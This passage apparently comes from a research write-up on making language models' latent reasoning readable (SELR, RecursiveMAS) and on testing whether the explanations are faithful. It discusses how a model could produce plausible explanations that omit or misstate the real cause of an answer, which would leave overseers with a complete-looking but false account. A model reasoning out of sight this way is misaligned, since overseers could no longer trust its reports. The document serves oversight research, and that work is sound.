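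The model reads a question, takes a fixed number of latent steps and gives an answer. In a separate pass, it receives the latent thoughts with an instruction to write out the reasoning they contain. For a question $q$, latent thoughts $z$, a correct answer $a$ and a reference chain of thought $c$, the basic version minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|a|}\ln p(a \mid q, z)\;-\;\frac{1}{|c|}\ln p(c \mid z)$$

where $|a|$ and $|c|$ are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the chain of thought. The first term rewards latent thoughts that lead to the right answer, and the second rewards thoughts from which the model can recover the written reasoning.

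The question $q$ appears only in the first term. If the model could see the ticket problem while explaining itself, it could solve it from scratch and write a sound explanation no matter what the vectors contained. Without the question, it has to get "6 × 7 = 42" from the latent thoughts, so its explanation is much better evidence of what the vectors contain.

For models that work only with text, training starts with one latent thought for each step of the reference reasoning. In a second stage, the researchers fix the number of latent thoughts and train the model to reconstruct the whole chain of reasoning from all of them. For questions about images, they use three latent thoughts, which stand for a summary, a description of the image and the reasoning. They keep training these models to explain one thought at a time, because the explanations got worse when the models had to reconstruct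 everything at once. The researchers also tried to teach the model when to stop its latent reasoning, but found this too hard to train, so they kept the number of steps fixed.

Zhao and colleagues report that SELR was more accurate than the baselines and used fewer tokens. This shows that readable latent thoughts need not make a system worse, but not that the explanations are faithful. In the first term, the model is given the question as well as its latent thoughts, so it could store a textbook solution in the vectors for the translator and work out the answer directly from the question. Both terms would then be low even though the explanation had little to do with the answer.

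Another problem is that the model learns to explain by reproducing reference reasoning, which is normally correct. It therefore gets little practice at describing errors, and an overseer most needs an explanation when the reasoning is wrong.

Someone could train a translator for RecursiveMAS using the target plans that Zou and colleagues already have. The translator would learn to write the planner's plan from the vectors that reach the critic, without seeing the question. Writing out every plan would bring back much of the computation that latent messages avoid, but an operator could save the vectors and translate only a random sample, or only the cases that led to complaints. A translator added afterwards might recover much less than SELR does, because SELR trains the reasoning model itself to make its thoughts explainable, while RecursiveMAS keeps its models frozen.

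### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

A simple control is to give the translator vectors from a different question. If it still writes a plausible plan for the original question, it is getting information from somewhere other than the vectors. SELR makes this unlikely by withholding the question from the translator, but a translator for a team of agents might be given more of the conversation.

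A stronger test is to change the latent thoughts and check the effect on the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes this general kind of intervention as one of three types of evaluation for written reasoning. On the ticket problem, a researcher could replace the critic's vectors with others that the translator renders as "6 × 8 = 48". If the solver uses what the explanation describes, its answer should change from 8 euros to 2. The researcher would have to hide the ticket price from the solver, which could otherwise redo the sum from the question.

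The reverse test is to find changes to the vectors that leave the explanation the same. If such a change alters the solver's answer, the explanation omits something important in the vectors. This is the more worrying failure for oversight, because the explanation would look complete.

Researchers can also plant a known cause, such as a hint in the planner's instructions that the answer is 9, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose hints like this changed the solver's answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the explanations mentioned the hint on only 10 of those 40. The explanations would have missed the real cause three times out of four, even if every sentence in them was sensible.

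Testing the translator on mistakes that arise naturally would also be useful, because planted hints may be easier to detect. Researchers could use the saved vectors from runs with wrong answers. If the translator wrote a flawless plan for every one of those runs, it would probably be reconstructing the standard solution. But some flawless plans would be accurate, since the solver can go wrong after receiving good vectors, as it may have done when it dropped $n = 24$ from its list. Researchers could separate the two cases by running the solver many times from the same saved vectors. If it usually reached the right answer, it probably made the original mistake while writing its answer. If it nearly always made the same mistake, and made it less often without the vectors, a flawless plan would be hard to believe.
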